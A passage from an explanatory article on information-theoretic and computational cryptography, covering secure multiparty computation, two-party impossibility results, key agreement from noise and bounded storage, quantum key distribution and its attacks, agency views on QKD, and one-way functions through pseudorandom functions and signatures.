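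*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) solved both problems by adding random polynomials that are zero at *x* = 0 and then reducing the degree. A simpler method uses the fact that a parabola's height at 0 is three times its height at 1, minus three times its height at 2, plus its height at 3. (Here that is 15 − 3 + 7 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11.) Alice, Bob and Carol each treat their own entry as a new secret and share it using a new random line. Each of them then takes three times the piece from Alice, minus three times the piece from Bob, plus the piece from Carol. If the new lines have slopes of 2, 4 and 9, the results are 0, 3 and 6. These lie on the line 8 + 3*x*, so any two people can now recover the product, 8, and the group can continue calculating.

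Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, multiplying two bits gives AND and subtracting a bit from 1 gives NOT, and these two operations can build every logic circuit. The result itself can still reveal someone's input. If three colleagues compute their average salary, two of them can use the average and their own salaries to work out the third.

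### How many of the parties can be dishonest?

Ben-Or and colleagues distinguish parties who are only curious from parties who cheat. Curious parties follow the instructions but pool everything they have seen. If all the parties are only curious, any coalition of fewer than half of them learns nothing beyond its own inputs and results. The limit comes from the multiplication step. If coalitions of *t* parties must learn nothing more, the polynomials have degree *t*. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2*t*, and it takes 2*t* + 1 parties to determine it.

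Malicious parties can also send false shares. Suppose three people hold shares on a line and one of them lies. Any two points lie on some line, so the shares alone don't reveal which pair is honest. With four people and one liar, three points lie on the true line and no other line can pass through more than two. In general, the honest parties can identify the right curve if fewer than a third of the group lies. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that any function can be computed under this limit with no chance of error. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached almost the same result that year in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, but with a very small chance of error.

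One-third is a hard limit in this setting. With more cheats than that, the honest parties can't agree on what a cheat has told them, because the cheat can tell each of them something different. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) raised the limit to just under half by assuming a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. A group of ten can then tolerate four cheats instead of three.

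Rabin and Ben-Or's main tool closely resembles the one-time tag. The dealer of a share *s* gives its holder an extra random number *y*, and gives the person who will later check the share the numbers *b* and *c* = *s* + *b*·*y*. To pass off a different share, the holder must guess the one value of *y* that fits it without knowing *b*, which succeeds with probability 1/(*p* − 1). Honest parties can therefore reject false shares individually instead of outvoting them. Some chance of error remains, and Rabin and Ben-Or proved that no protocol can remove it once a third or more of the parties may cheat.

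*Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) showed that one component of their original protocol fails against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, although cryptographers had believed the component was secure. The paper supplied replacements that resist this attacker, so the limit of just under half still holds.

All of these protocols also need a private, authenticated channel between every pair of parties. Chaum and colleagues suggest handing over slips of paper or using secret-key encryption. If the channels rely on AES, an unbounded eavesdropper can read the shares in transit and reconstruct the inputs, although the Chaum protocol still guarantees a correct result. To keep the inputs unconditionally secret over a network, ten people would need 45 one-time pads, one for each pair, and every multiplication would use up part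 of each pad.

### Why two people on their own can't do it

Each of these guarantees replaces the usual limit on the attacker's computation with a limit on what the attacker sees or controls. The forger hasn't seen *a* and *b*, the thief has fewer than *k* shares, and the cheaters are a minority. The proofs assume the attacker stays within these limits and don't cover how hard it is to steal a share or bribe a party.

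No such limit can be assumed when two people distrust each other, because either may be the attacker, who then controls half the group and sees every message. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that two parties can't even compute the OR of two bits without leaking information. Suppose Alice and Bob can each veto a plan and want to learn only whether at least one of them has done so. If Alice vetoes, the plan fails whatever Bob does, so she shouldn't find out whether he vetoed too.

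Suppose a protocol does this perfectly. If Alice vetoes, she learns nothing about Bob's choice, so any conversation must be equally likely whether or not Bob vetoes. The same is true with the names swapped. A conversation that can occur when both veto can therefore also occur when only Alice does, and when only Bob does. Each person's messages depend only on their own choice, their own coin flips and the messages so far, so the same conversation can also occur when neither vetoes. If Alice hasn't vetoed and this conversation occurs, she can't tell whether Bob has. Since the result then depends entirely on Bob's choice, she can't know the result, and the protocol doesn't work.

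A protocol that gives the right answer must therefore leak information, which an unbounded party can extract by trying all the coin flips the other might have made. With computational security, two people can compute the OR safely, because neither can finish that search. Curious coalitions must stay below half in larger groups for the same reason, since two halves of a group are in the same position as Alice and Bob. The argument doesn't apply to a few functions. For example, two people can safely compute the sum of their numbers, because each can work out the other's number from the sum anyway.

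The impossibility extends to *oblivious transfer*, a building block for two-party protocols. Alice puts in two bits, Bob chooses one and learns it, and Alice doesn't find out which he chose. An unconditionally secure way to do this would let them compute the OR. Alice would put in her bit and a 1, Bob would take the 1 if he vetoes and Alice's bit if he doesn't, and he would tell her what he got. So no such method can exist using ordinary messages alone.

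Two people can't have unconditionally secure *commitment*. In a commitment scheme, Alice fixes a bit now and reveals it later. Bob mustn't be able to read it early, and Alice mustn't be able to change it. If the messages Bob has received are consistent with both 0 and 1, an unbounded Alice can find coin flips that would have produced the same messages for the other bit, and claim she used those. If the messages are consistent with only one bit, an unbounded Bob can work out which. A larger group with enough honest members can have unconditionally secure commitment, because Alice can divide her bit into shares and distribute them among the members.

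Dominic Mayers, and separately Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi-Fung Chau, proved in 1997 that quantum messages don't make unconditionally secure commitment possible. If the quantum state Bob holds is the same for both bits, Alice can turn a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1 by operating only on the part of the system she kept. Quantum communication is more useful to two people who trust each other and want to agree on a key that an eavesdropper doesn't know.

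Maurer notes that two parties who don't trust each other can build oblivious transfer from a noisy channel. Bob doesn't receive everything Alice sent, and Alice doesn't know which parts he missed. The guarantee holds only if neither of them can remove the noise.

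## Can two strangers agree on a secret that an unlimited attacker cannot learn?

One-time pads and authentication tags require users to share a key already, and the group protocols require private channels. Two strangers have neither. If they can exchange only ordinary messages, and an attacker with unlimited computing power reads every one, they cannot agree on a secret. They can agree on one only if something physical, such as noise, the attacker's limited storage or quantum mechanics, keeps the attacker from getting a full copy of what they send.

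### Why public keys fail against an unbounded attacker

In a public-key scheme, the receiver runs a key-generation program on a string of random bits, *r*, and gets a public key and a private key. Everyone knows the program. An unbounded attacker can therefore read any ciphertext as follows:

1. Run the program on every possible *r* until it outputs the receiver's public key.
2. Take the private key that came out with it.
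3. Decrypt the ciphertext with that private key.

This private key may differ from the receiver's, but it works just as well. The sender encrypted using only the public key, so the ciphertext has to decrypt correctly under every private key the program could have paired with that public key. If the scheme allows occasional decryption errors, the attacker lists every matching *r* and picks the most likely message. In RSA, for example, the program picks two secret primes and publishes their product. If the product is 3,233, an attacker who tries pairs of primes soon finds 53 × 61, the only pair that fits.

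If *r* has 256 bits, the search takes up to 2^256 runs, which no real computer could finish. But an unlimited attacker can tell from the public key when to stop, and has no way to tell when searching through one-time pad keys.

Longer conversations don't help Alice and Bob hide a key from an unlimited Eve. Suppose they exchange messages and then each compute a key, while Eve listens. As in the veto example, each person's messages depend only on their own coin flips and the conversation so far, so any flips that fit Alice's side of the conversation can occur with any that fit Bob's. If two of Alice's possibilities led to different keys, Bob's key could match only one of them, and the protocol would sometimes fail. So in a protocol that always works, all the remaining possibilities lead to the same key. Eve can search for any flips that fit Alice's side and compute the key from them. The same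 search breaks Merkle's puzzles, an early scheme that makes Eve work much harder than the users.

Maurer (1993), in *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information*, gave upper bounds on the key two people can create. One of them is

H(S) ≤ min[ I(X;Y), I(X;Y | Z) ]

Here S is the key, and X, Y and Z are what Alice, Bob and Eve know before the discussion. I(X;Y) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. I(X;Y | Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. For strangers, I(X;Y) is zero, so they cannot agree on a secret key. To do so, they need something in common that Eve only partly knows.

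### Secrecy from a noisy channel

In 1975, Aaron Wyner studied a *wiretap channel*, in which the eavesdropper receives a worse copy of the signal than the receiver does. Suppose noise flips 1% of the receiver's bits and 10% of the eavesdropper's, at random. The uncertainty from an error rate *e* is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits for each bit sent, which is about 0.08 for the receiver and 0.47 for the eavesdropper. The *secrecy capacity*, the highest rate at which the sender can transmit secret information, is the difference:

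h(0.10) − h(0.01) ≈ 0.469 − 0.081 ≈ 0.39 secret bits per use

To see where the 0.39 comes from, take 1,000 uses of the channel. The receiver can extract up to 919 bits of information from them and the eavesdropper up to 531. So the sender mixes 388 bits of message with 531 fresh random bits, using a code in which the random bits take up everything the eavesdropper can extract. The receiver decodes all 919 bits and throws the random ones away. Alice and Bob need no key, and Eve's computing power doesn't matter. (These are limits that codes approach as the blocks get longer.)

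But a better antenna would help Eve. If it lowers her error rate to 1%, the secrecy capacity is zero, and the sender cannot measure Eve's equipment.

With public discussion, Alice and Bob don't need a better channel than Eve's. In Maurer's example, a satellite broadcasts random bits. Alice and Bob can agree on a key as long as Eve's reception is imperfect, even if they receive 49.9% of the bits wrongly and she receives only 0.1% wrongly.

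A less extreme case shows how this can work. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 20% of the bits wrong and Eve gets 10% wrong, all independently. Bob's copy differs from Alice's in 32% of places, and Eve's differs from Alice's in only 26%. Alice picks a secret random bit, XORs it with each of five of her received bits, and announces the five results. Bob XORs these with his own five bits, which gives him five votes on Alice's secret bit. He keeps the bit only if the votes are unanimous, which happens about 15% of the time, and publicly tells Alice whether he kept it. Among the bits he keeps, Bob is wrong about 2.3% of the time. Eve, who takes the majority of her own five votes, is wrong about 3.6% of the time. Bob ends up more accurate than Eve because he keeps only the rounds in which his votes agree, and Eve has to accept his choice even where her own votes are split.

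TU Berlin's *Secret Key Generation from Common Randomness* describes how to turn such an advantage into a key. Alice sends enough extra information to correct Bob's errors, and Eve learns something from it too. In a step called *privacy amplification*, Alice and Bob then shorten the string with a randomly chosen *universal hash function*, the kind Carter and Wegman used for authentication tags. If Eve knows 300 bits of a 1,000-bit string, hashing it down to 600 bits leaves her with, on average, less than 2^−99 bits of information about the result.

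The discussion can be public, but Alice has to know that she is talking to Bob. Maurer notes that the parties can sometimes recognize each other by how well their noisy data match, so they don't need an authenticated channel. This fails if Eve can make her own data pass for Bob's. In the satellite example, she can do this when she has the best reception, by adding random errors to her copy until it is as bad as his. Alice and Bob then need some other way to authenticate their messages.

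### A broadcast too large to store

Alice and Bob could also rely on a public stream of random bits too long for Eve to store in full. Maurer describes a version for users who already share a short key of, say, 5,000 bits. The key determines which bits of the stream they read and how they combine them, and they can derive a gigabyte of new key this way. Whatever strategy Eve uses, she almost certainly learns nothing about the new key unless she examines a substantial fraction of the stream, such as half. Shannon's bound doesn't apply because Eve never has the whole stream.

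Mitchell's *A storage complexity based analogue of Maurer key establishment using public channels* describes a version for strangers. Each stores bits from random positions in the stream. Afterwards, they announce the positions and keep only the bits that both stored.

For example, take a stream of 10^18 bits (125 petabytes). If Alice and Bob each store 10^11 bits (12.5 gigabytes), they will have about 10,000 positions in common. Suppose Eve stored half the stream. She had to choose which bits to keep before she knew those positions, so she has only about 5,000 of the 10,000 shared bits. If Alice and Bob then hash the shared bits down to 4,000, Eve knows practically nothing about the result.

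In this example Eve has five million times as much storage as Alice or Bob and still fails. In general, two strangers must each store at least about the square root of the stream's length, or they will have no positions in common. Stefan Dziembowski and Ueli Maurer proved in 2004 that no protocol for strangers does much better. An attacker with roughly the square of the honest users' storage can therefore learn the secret. If the users already share a short key, they need to store very little, and the secret is safe even if Eve stores any fixed fraction of the stream short of the whole.

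Buying more disks after the stream has passed doesn't help Eve, because she can no longer record the bits she missed. Maurer notes that the new key stays secret even if she later obtains the original one. With ordinary encryption, by contrast, an attacker can record the ciphertext today and wait for a better algorithm.

The storage limit is hard to guarantee, though. A government could afford the 6,250 20-terabyte drives needed to record the entire stream in the example. Broadcasting that stream at a trillion bits per second would also take more than 11 days. A larger stream would be harder to store, but Alice and Bob would have to wait longer for their key.

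Strangers can't, in general, safely combine the two methods by creating the short key with an ordinary public-key scheme, even if Eve can't break that scheme before the stream ends. Dziembowski and Maurer constructed a key-agreement scheme that is secure by the standard definition but gives no security at all when used this way.

### Quantum key distribution, step by step

*Quantum key distribution* (QKD) uses the laws of physics to limit what Eve can copy. Most systems are based on BB84, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984. Alice sends single photons, each carrying a bit in its polarization. She encodes each bit in one of two *bases*, either horizontal and vertical (written +) or the two diagonals (written ×). Measuring a photon in the basis Alice used gives her bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original information.

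| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's random bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's random basis | + | × | + | + | × | × | + | × |
| Bob's random basis | + | + | + | × | × | × | × | + |
| Bob's result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit they keep | 1 | – | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – | – |

After Bob measures the photons, the two announce their bases but not their bits, and discard the results where the bases differ. About half remain. They compare a random sample of the remaining bits to estimate the error rate, then discard the sample. If the rate is low enough, they correct the errors and apply privacy amplification to what is left.

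Eve can't make a perfect copy of an unknown photon and wait for Alice to announce the basis. If she measures each photon in a random basis and sends Bob a replacement, she picks the wrong basis half the time. When she picks wrong, Bob's result is random, so it is wrong half the time. This gives an error rate of 25% among the bits Alice and Bob keep. The chance that a sample of 100 bits shows no errors is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

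Eve could measure only some of the photons, or use subtler quantum attacks, and ordinary equipment causes errors too. Alice and Bob can't tell these apart, so they attribute every error to Eve. In 2000, Peter Shor and John Preskill gave a short proof that with an error rate *Q* and a long enough run, the share of the remaining bits that can become secret key is at least

1 − 2h(Q)

They give up one h(Q) to correct the errors and the other to remove what Eve may have learned. At an error rate of 3%, they can keep about 61% of the bits. At about 11%, h(Q) reaches one-half and the share is zero. (More elaborate discussion between Alice and Bob raises the threshold to about 20%.)

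None of this lets Alice check who is at the other end. Eve could cut the fibre, run BB84 with Alice while posing as Bob, and run it with Bob while posing as Alice. To prevent this, Alice and Bob authenticate their public messages. They can use one-time tags made with a short shared key, and set aside part of each new QKD key for the next run. In that case they weren't strangers, and QKD has lengthened a secret they already had. Real strangers can use digital signatures, which need a hardness assumption, but that assumption has to hold only while they run the protocol. If someone breaks the signature scheme a year later, the key remains secret because it is too late to impersonate Bob in that run.

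The message is unconditionally secure only if the users also encrypt it with the key as a one-time pad, which many don't plan to do. In FedTech's *A Guide to Quantum Key Distribution for the Federal Government* (2026), Andrew Benhase of Cisco describes the aim as resetting an adversary's "math problem" every 48 hours. Each key then protects less traffic, but an unbounded attacker can still solve each problem.

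Distance is another problem. Good fibre loses about 99% of photons over 100 kilometres, and amplifiers can't make up the loss because the rule that stops Eve from copying photons applies to them too. Over 1,000 kilometres, one photon in 10^20 arrives, so a source that sends ten billion a second would deliver one about every 300 years. In 2023 a Chinese team covered about 1,000 kilometres of fibre by having both ends send light to a station in the middle, but the link produced only a few thousandths of a bit per second. Most long links pass the key through *trusted relays*, which decrypt and re-encrypt it, so anyone who controls a relay can read it. Eurasia Review's *Can Quantum Technology Save The Internet?* describes a link of more than 12,900 kilometres between China and South Africa that protected images with a one-time pad, but both ends had to trust the satellite that connected them.

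### When the equipment doesn't match the proof

The security proof for BB84 assumes that the devices behave exactly as specified. In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues used bright light to take control of the detectors in two commercial systems.

Such a detector normally clicks when a single photon arrives. If Eve shines a steady bright light into it, it stops responding to single photons and clicks only when a pulse exceeds a certain brightness. After "blinding" Bob's detectors this way, Eve measures each of Alice's photons in a random basis and sends Bob a bright pulse carrying her result. If Bob chooses the same basis, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks and gives him Eve's bit. If he chooses the other basis, the pulse splits between two detectors and neither half is bright enough. Bob therefore registers only the photons for which he and Eve chose the same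 basis, so she gets the entire key without causing extra errors. Bob sees only that some photons went missing, which he expects anyway.

Eve can also shine light into Alice's device and read its settings from the reflection, or shift the arrival times of photons so that one of Bob's detectors is more likely to click than the other. Manufacturers can add a countermeasure for each attack they know about. A design from 2012 goes further by moving all the detectors to a station between Alice and Bob that nobody needs to trust, but Alice and Bob still have to trust their light sources.

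*Device-independent* QKD tries to remove the need to trust the quantum devices at all. Alice and Bob share pairs of entangled particles and choose at random how to measure each one. They use part of the data to compute a score, *S*, that measures how strongly their results are correlated. Devices whose answers are fixed in advance can't score above 2 on average, while quantum mechanics allows about 2.83. A high enough score therefore limits what anybody else, including the manufacturer, can know about the results. Alice and Bob must still choose their measurements independently of the devices, prevent results from leaking out of their laboratories, and authenticate their messages.

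These experiments are difficult because losing too many particles would let a dishonest device fake the score. In 2022 a team using trapped ions produced a key over 3.5 metres of fibre. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the distance to kilometres, as did *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* (2026), which used trapped ions. *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (Meiers, Haen and colleagues, 2026) needed an atom at only one end of the link.

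| Experiment | Fibre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km | An estimated 135,300 secret bits in 624 hours |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 km | A positive key rate, but only if the run were endless |
| *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* | 10 km | 1,917 secret bits from 405,000 entangled pairs |
| *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* | 101 km | A positive key rate, but only if the run were endless |
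| Meiers and colleagues | 25 km | An estimated 69 bits from 10,908 pairs, on the same condition, and no final key |

Lu and colleagues' 11-kilometre run averaged 0.06 bits per second, so generating an AES-256 key would take over an hour. The 26-day run yielded about 17 kilobytes, enough one-time pad for a few pages of text. The fibre was on spools, with both atoms in one laboratory, so the experiment did not rule out signals between the two ends during measurement. The estimate also allows a failure probability of one in 100,000, which is high for cryptography. Lowering that to one in 10^15 would shorten the key by about a third.

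In *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (2025), Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues propose simpler equipment and calculate that it would work over longer distances than existing protocols. They acknowledge that photon loss and imperfect detectors still severely limit practical use.

### Why security agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't recommend QKD for the government's most sensitive networks. Its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists five objections: QKD doesn't authenticate the sender, it needs special hardware, it often needs trusted relays, its security is hard to validate, and an attacker can easily interrupt it. The NSA considers post-quantum cryptography cheaper and its risks better understood. The agency restated its position in October 2026. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With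 a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a new argument, that a certified system's security can erode after deployment.

Other agencies have reached similar conclusions. In *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre refuses to support QKD for government or military use and advises everyone else not to rely on it alone. The US defence department doesn't currently allow it for distributing keys, according to FedTech. France's ANSSI is slightly more favourable. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, it accepts a few niche uses, such as an extra layer of protection on a link between two fixed points, but much prefers post-quantum algorithms.

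Many of the replies come from companies that sell QKD. In *Applicability of QKD* (2023), written for the vendor Terra Quantum, Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues call the NSA's scepticism poorly justified. In the Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), a group that included Toshiba and ID Quantique welcomed the NCSC's decision that year to allow QKD in industry and critical infrastructure. The physicists Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf argued in 2023 that some of the NSA's objections are unjustified and that others describe problems engineers can expect to solve.

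The authentication objection is the weakest of the five, since a short shared key or a signature that stays secure for a few minutes is enough. The objection about relays may weaken if *quantum repeaters* become practical, because they would extend entanglement without having to be trusted. *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* reports entanglement over 10 kilometres that lasted 550 milliseconds, longer than the average of 450 it took to create. A repeater needs entanglement to last that long so that it can join two links. Interruptions are partly an engineering problem. According to Eurasia Review, China's national network lost 5.13 hours of key service between Harbin and Beijing over ten weeks, but none between Beijing and Wuhan, where the operators had alternative routes. The validation objection is much harder to answer. Detector blinding showed that commercial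 equipment could fall far short of its security proof, and device-independent systems are still too slow to replace that equipment.

But the agencies' preferred alternative relies on unproven hardness assumptions, which drew new attention in late 2026. On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that Anthropic had found a method quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though this threat is so far largely hypothetical. The NSA and the NCSC both responded by urging organizations to move promptly to post-quantum cryptography.

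Users who can use both QKD and a post-quantum scheme can create a key with each, both the same length, and XOR the two. An attacker then has to learn both keys to know the result, so a flaw in the QKD detectors or a new algorithm that breaks the post-quantum scheme would not be enough on its own to reveal it.

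## Why does practical encryption need an unproven assumption?

Most users can't supply key as fast as they produce messages, whether by courier or quantum link, so they encrypt gigabytes with 128 or 256 bits of key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can break any such cipher by trying every key. Barak (2007) says in *Lecture 3* that the program to do this takes about ten lines of code. But the search takes about 2^n steps for an *n*-bit key, and he estimates that supercomputers on every atom in the observable universe couldn't finish 2^1000 steps before the sun collapses.

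However, a large number of keys does not protect a cipher against a program that does better than trying every key. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, yet people break it by hand by counting how often each symbol occurs. To say that a short-key cipher is secure is to claim that no fast attack exists. Secure short-key ciphers can exist only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do.

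### What a one-way function is

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Formally, a function *f* from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- A polynomial-time algorithm computes *f*(*x*) from *x*.
- For every polynomial-time algorithm *A*, which may toss coins, the probability that *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) is negligible in *n*, where *x* is a random *n*-bit string.

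*A* succeeds if it finds any input that gives the right output, even if that input isn't *x*. So a function that sends every input to 0 is not one-way, although nobody can recover *x* from its output.

Goldwasser uses multiplication as an example. Inverting it means finding two numbers with a given product. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, and then 2 and half the product are a valid answer. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors when both numbers are large primes, which happens about one time in 500,000 for two random 1,024-bit numbers. Multiplication therefore seems to be a *weak* one-way function, which means that every efficient algorithm fails to invert it on some non-negligible fraction of inputs.

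Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to strengthen a weak one-way function by applying it to many separate inputs at once. If the function multiplies two numbers, for example, inverting the combined function on five million pairs means factoring all five million products. On average, about ten of those pairs consist of two primes, and the chance that none do is about one in 20,000.

### Every short-key cipher contains a one-way function

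Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that many cryptographic tasks are impossible without one-way functions. For encryption, the argument is short. Take a cipher that encrypts 256-bit messages with 128-bit keys, and define

f(k, m) = (Enc(k, m), m)

This function outputs both the ciphertext and the message. It is easy to compute because encryption is easy to compute. Suppose some efficient program inverts it 10% of the time. Given a message and its ciphertext, the program then has a 10% chance of finding a key that encrypts the message to that ciphertext.

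An attacker can use this program to break the cipher. She picks two random messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and receives a ciphertext *c* of one of them. She runs the program on *c* and *m*₁ and checks any key it returns. If *c* encrypts *m*₁, she gets a working key 10% of the time. If *c* encrypts *m*₀, there is almost never a key to find, because the 2^128 keys decrypt *c* to at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible messages, and the chance that *m*₁ is one of them is at most 2^−128. So if she gets a working key, the message was almost certainly *m*₁. Therefore, if the cipher is secure, no such program exists and *f* is one-way.

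The argument works even if the message is only one bit longer than the key. Up to half of all messages could then fit the ciphertext, so the proof shows only that no efficient program inverts *f* much more than half the time. That makes *f* a weak one-way function, and Yao's method turns it into a strong one.

The argument doesn't apply to the one-time pad, where some key fits every message, so finding one tells the attacker nothing.

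Digital signatures also need one-way functions. The key-generation program turns random bits into a public key, and a forger who could invert that step would get a working private key. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, state the general rule that neither encryption nor signatures are possible without one-way functions. (This covers only computational security, since the one-time pad needs none.)

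### How a fast NP algorithm would recover a key

If one-way functions exist, P and NP must differ. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that if P = NP, anyone can invert an efficiently computable function, because checking a guess is easy. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, so an attacker who wants a key has to ask a series of them, each revealing one bit.

Suppose the attacker has some plaintext and the matching ciphertext, and only the key 0110 connects them.

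| Does a key that fits start with … | Answer | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0? | Yes | 0 |
| 00? | No | 01 |
| 010? | No | 011 |
| 0110? | Yes | 0110 |

Each question is in NP, because anyone can confirm a "yes" by encrypting the plaintext with a key that starts with those bits. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program can answer every such question. Finding an AES-128 key would then take 128 questions instead of up to 2^128 trials. If several keys fit, the attacker still finds one of them.

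Cryptographers have to assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough for practical encryption, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on average.

### From a one-way function to a working cipher

One-way functions are also enough for secret-key encryption, although a one-way function by itself may reveal a lot about its input. For example, Goldwasser notes that *g*^*x* mod *p*, which many cryptographers believe is one-way for suitable *g* and *p*, reveals the last bit of *x*.

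In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a bit that every one-way function hides. Pick a random string *r* as long as *x*, publish *f*(*x*) and *r*, and compute

b = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ mod 2

*r* selects some of the bits of *x*, and *b* is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. If *x* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, *r* selects the second and third bits of *x*, which are 0 and 1, so *b* is 1.

If a program could always predict *b* from *f*(*x*) and *r*, an attacker could invert *f* by setting *r* to 1000 to get the first bit of *x*, 0100 to get the second, and so on. If the program is right for only 90% of the choices of *r*, the attacker runs it on a random *r* and on the same *r* with its first bit flipped. The correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of *x* is 1. The program gets both right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of *r* determines the bit.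 Goldreich and Levin gave a harder proof for programs that do only slightly better than a coin flip. It produces a short list of candidates for *x*, which the attacker tests by computing *f* on each.

Hidden bits can be used to build a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. No efficient test can tell this string from a truly random one with more than negligible advantage. Suppose *f* is a *permutation*, meaning it only rearranges the *n*-bit strings, so *f*(*x*) is as random as *x*. Starting with the seed as *x*, the generator outputs the hidden bit of *x*, replaces *x* with *f*(*x*), and repeats until the string is long enough.

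To see why the output passes every test, suppose that some test can distinguish a million bits of it from random bits with an advantage of 1%. If we replace the generated bits with random ones, one at a time, the advantage falls to zero after a million replacements, so at least one replacement must reduce it by a hundred-millionth or more. At that point we can use the test to predict a hidden bit slightly better than chance, which can help us invert *f*.

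The output of a general one-way function may be far from random, because many inputs can lead to the same output. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby solved this problem with universal hash functions, which Alice and Bob also use for privacy amplification. In 1999 they published the full proof that any one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator.

The sender can now XOR the message with the generator's output. A ciphertext made with a truly random pad reveals nothing about the message. So if a program could extract information about the message when the pad comes from the generator, it could also be used to tell the generator's output from random bits, which would contradict the proof.

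Shannon's bound still applies against an unbounded attacker, because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. But an efficient attacker can't list those strings or find any other sign that the pad isn't random. Goldwasser cites a proof that two efficiently produced distributions can be far apart in this way, yet indistinguishable by any efficient test, exactly when one-way functions exist.

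With a plain generator, the two parties must also keep track of which pad bits they have used. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, removed this inconvenience by building a *pseudorandom function*, which gives random-looking outputs for any inputs in any order. They start with a generator that doubles its seed, and call the left half of its output G₀(*s*) and the right half G₁(*s*). Each bit of the input decides which half to keep and feed back in. The value at 011, for example, is

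F(011) = G₁(G₁(G₀(s)))

With 128-bit inputs, there are 2^128 values, far too many to write down, but computing any one of them takes only 128 uses of the generator. Goldreich and colleagues proved that no efficient program can distinguish *F* from a truly random function, even if it can obtain the function's values at inputs it selects.

To encrypt a 128-bit block *m*, the sender picks a random 128-bit *r* and sends *r* along with *m* ⊕ *F*(*r*). If the sender picked the same *r* twice, two blocks would share a pad, but the chance of any repeat after a trillion blocks is about one in 700 trillion. The two parties can also use *F*(*m*), with a separate key, as an authentication tag.

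Secure short-key encryption therefore exists if and only if one-way functions exist, as *Lecture 2* (Kalai, 2025) states. AES doesn't use the construction from one-way functions, which would be much slower, so a proof that one-way functions exist would not show that AES is secure. But AES-128 would be insecure if a fast program could find its keys from a few blocks of known plaintext.

### Signatures from any one-way function

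Digital signatures need no stronger assumption than secret-key encryption, even though anyone can check them with a public key. In 1979, Leslie Lamport described a scheme for signing one message. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes *f* of both. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. A forger who wants to change a bit from 0 to 1 needs the string for 1, and finding one that works means inverting *f*.

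For a 256-bit message and 256-bit strings, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and the signature 8. The key works only once, because signing two different messages would reveal both strings for some bits. To sign more messages, the signer must use old keys to approve new public keys, shortening each new key with a special hash function before signing it. Moni Naor and Moti Yung built this kind of hash function from any one-way permutation in 1989, and John Rompel built it from any one-way function a year later.

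### A function that is one-way if any function is

Levin showed that an explicit function is one-way if any one-way function exists. One version lists all possible programs in order. It cuts its input into *n* blocks of *n* bits, runs each of the first *n* programs on the corresponding block for at most *n*² steps, and outputs all the results.

If a one-way function exists, then one exists that finishes within *n*² steps, because padding the input with unused bits makes the running time shorter relative to the input's length. Some program on the list, say number 5,000, computes this function. Once *n* reaches 5,000, inverting the combined function requires inverting this program too, so the combined function is one-way.

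This function is useless in practice. A program 1,000 bits long comes about 2^1000 places down the list, so the input would need more blocks than anyone could store. But one-way functions exist if and only if this particular function is hard to invert.

### Merkle's puzzles

Public-key encryption appears to need more than a one-way function. If a sender publishes *f*(*x*), the intended receiver can't recover *x* any more easily than an attacker can. The receiver needs a *trapdoor*, secret information that makes *f* easy to invert, such as the two prime factors of a large public number. Goldwasser observes that trapdoor functions are much harder to find than one-way functions, because they seem to require more hidden structure.

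Ralph Merkle found a way to do without a trapdoor in 1974, as a student at Berkeley, although his instructor rejected the project. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, describe his method using a hash function that behaves like a random function:

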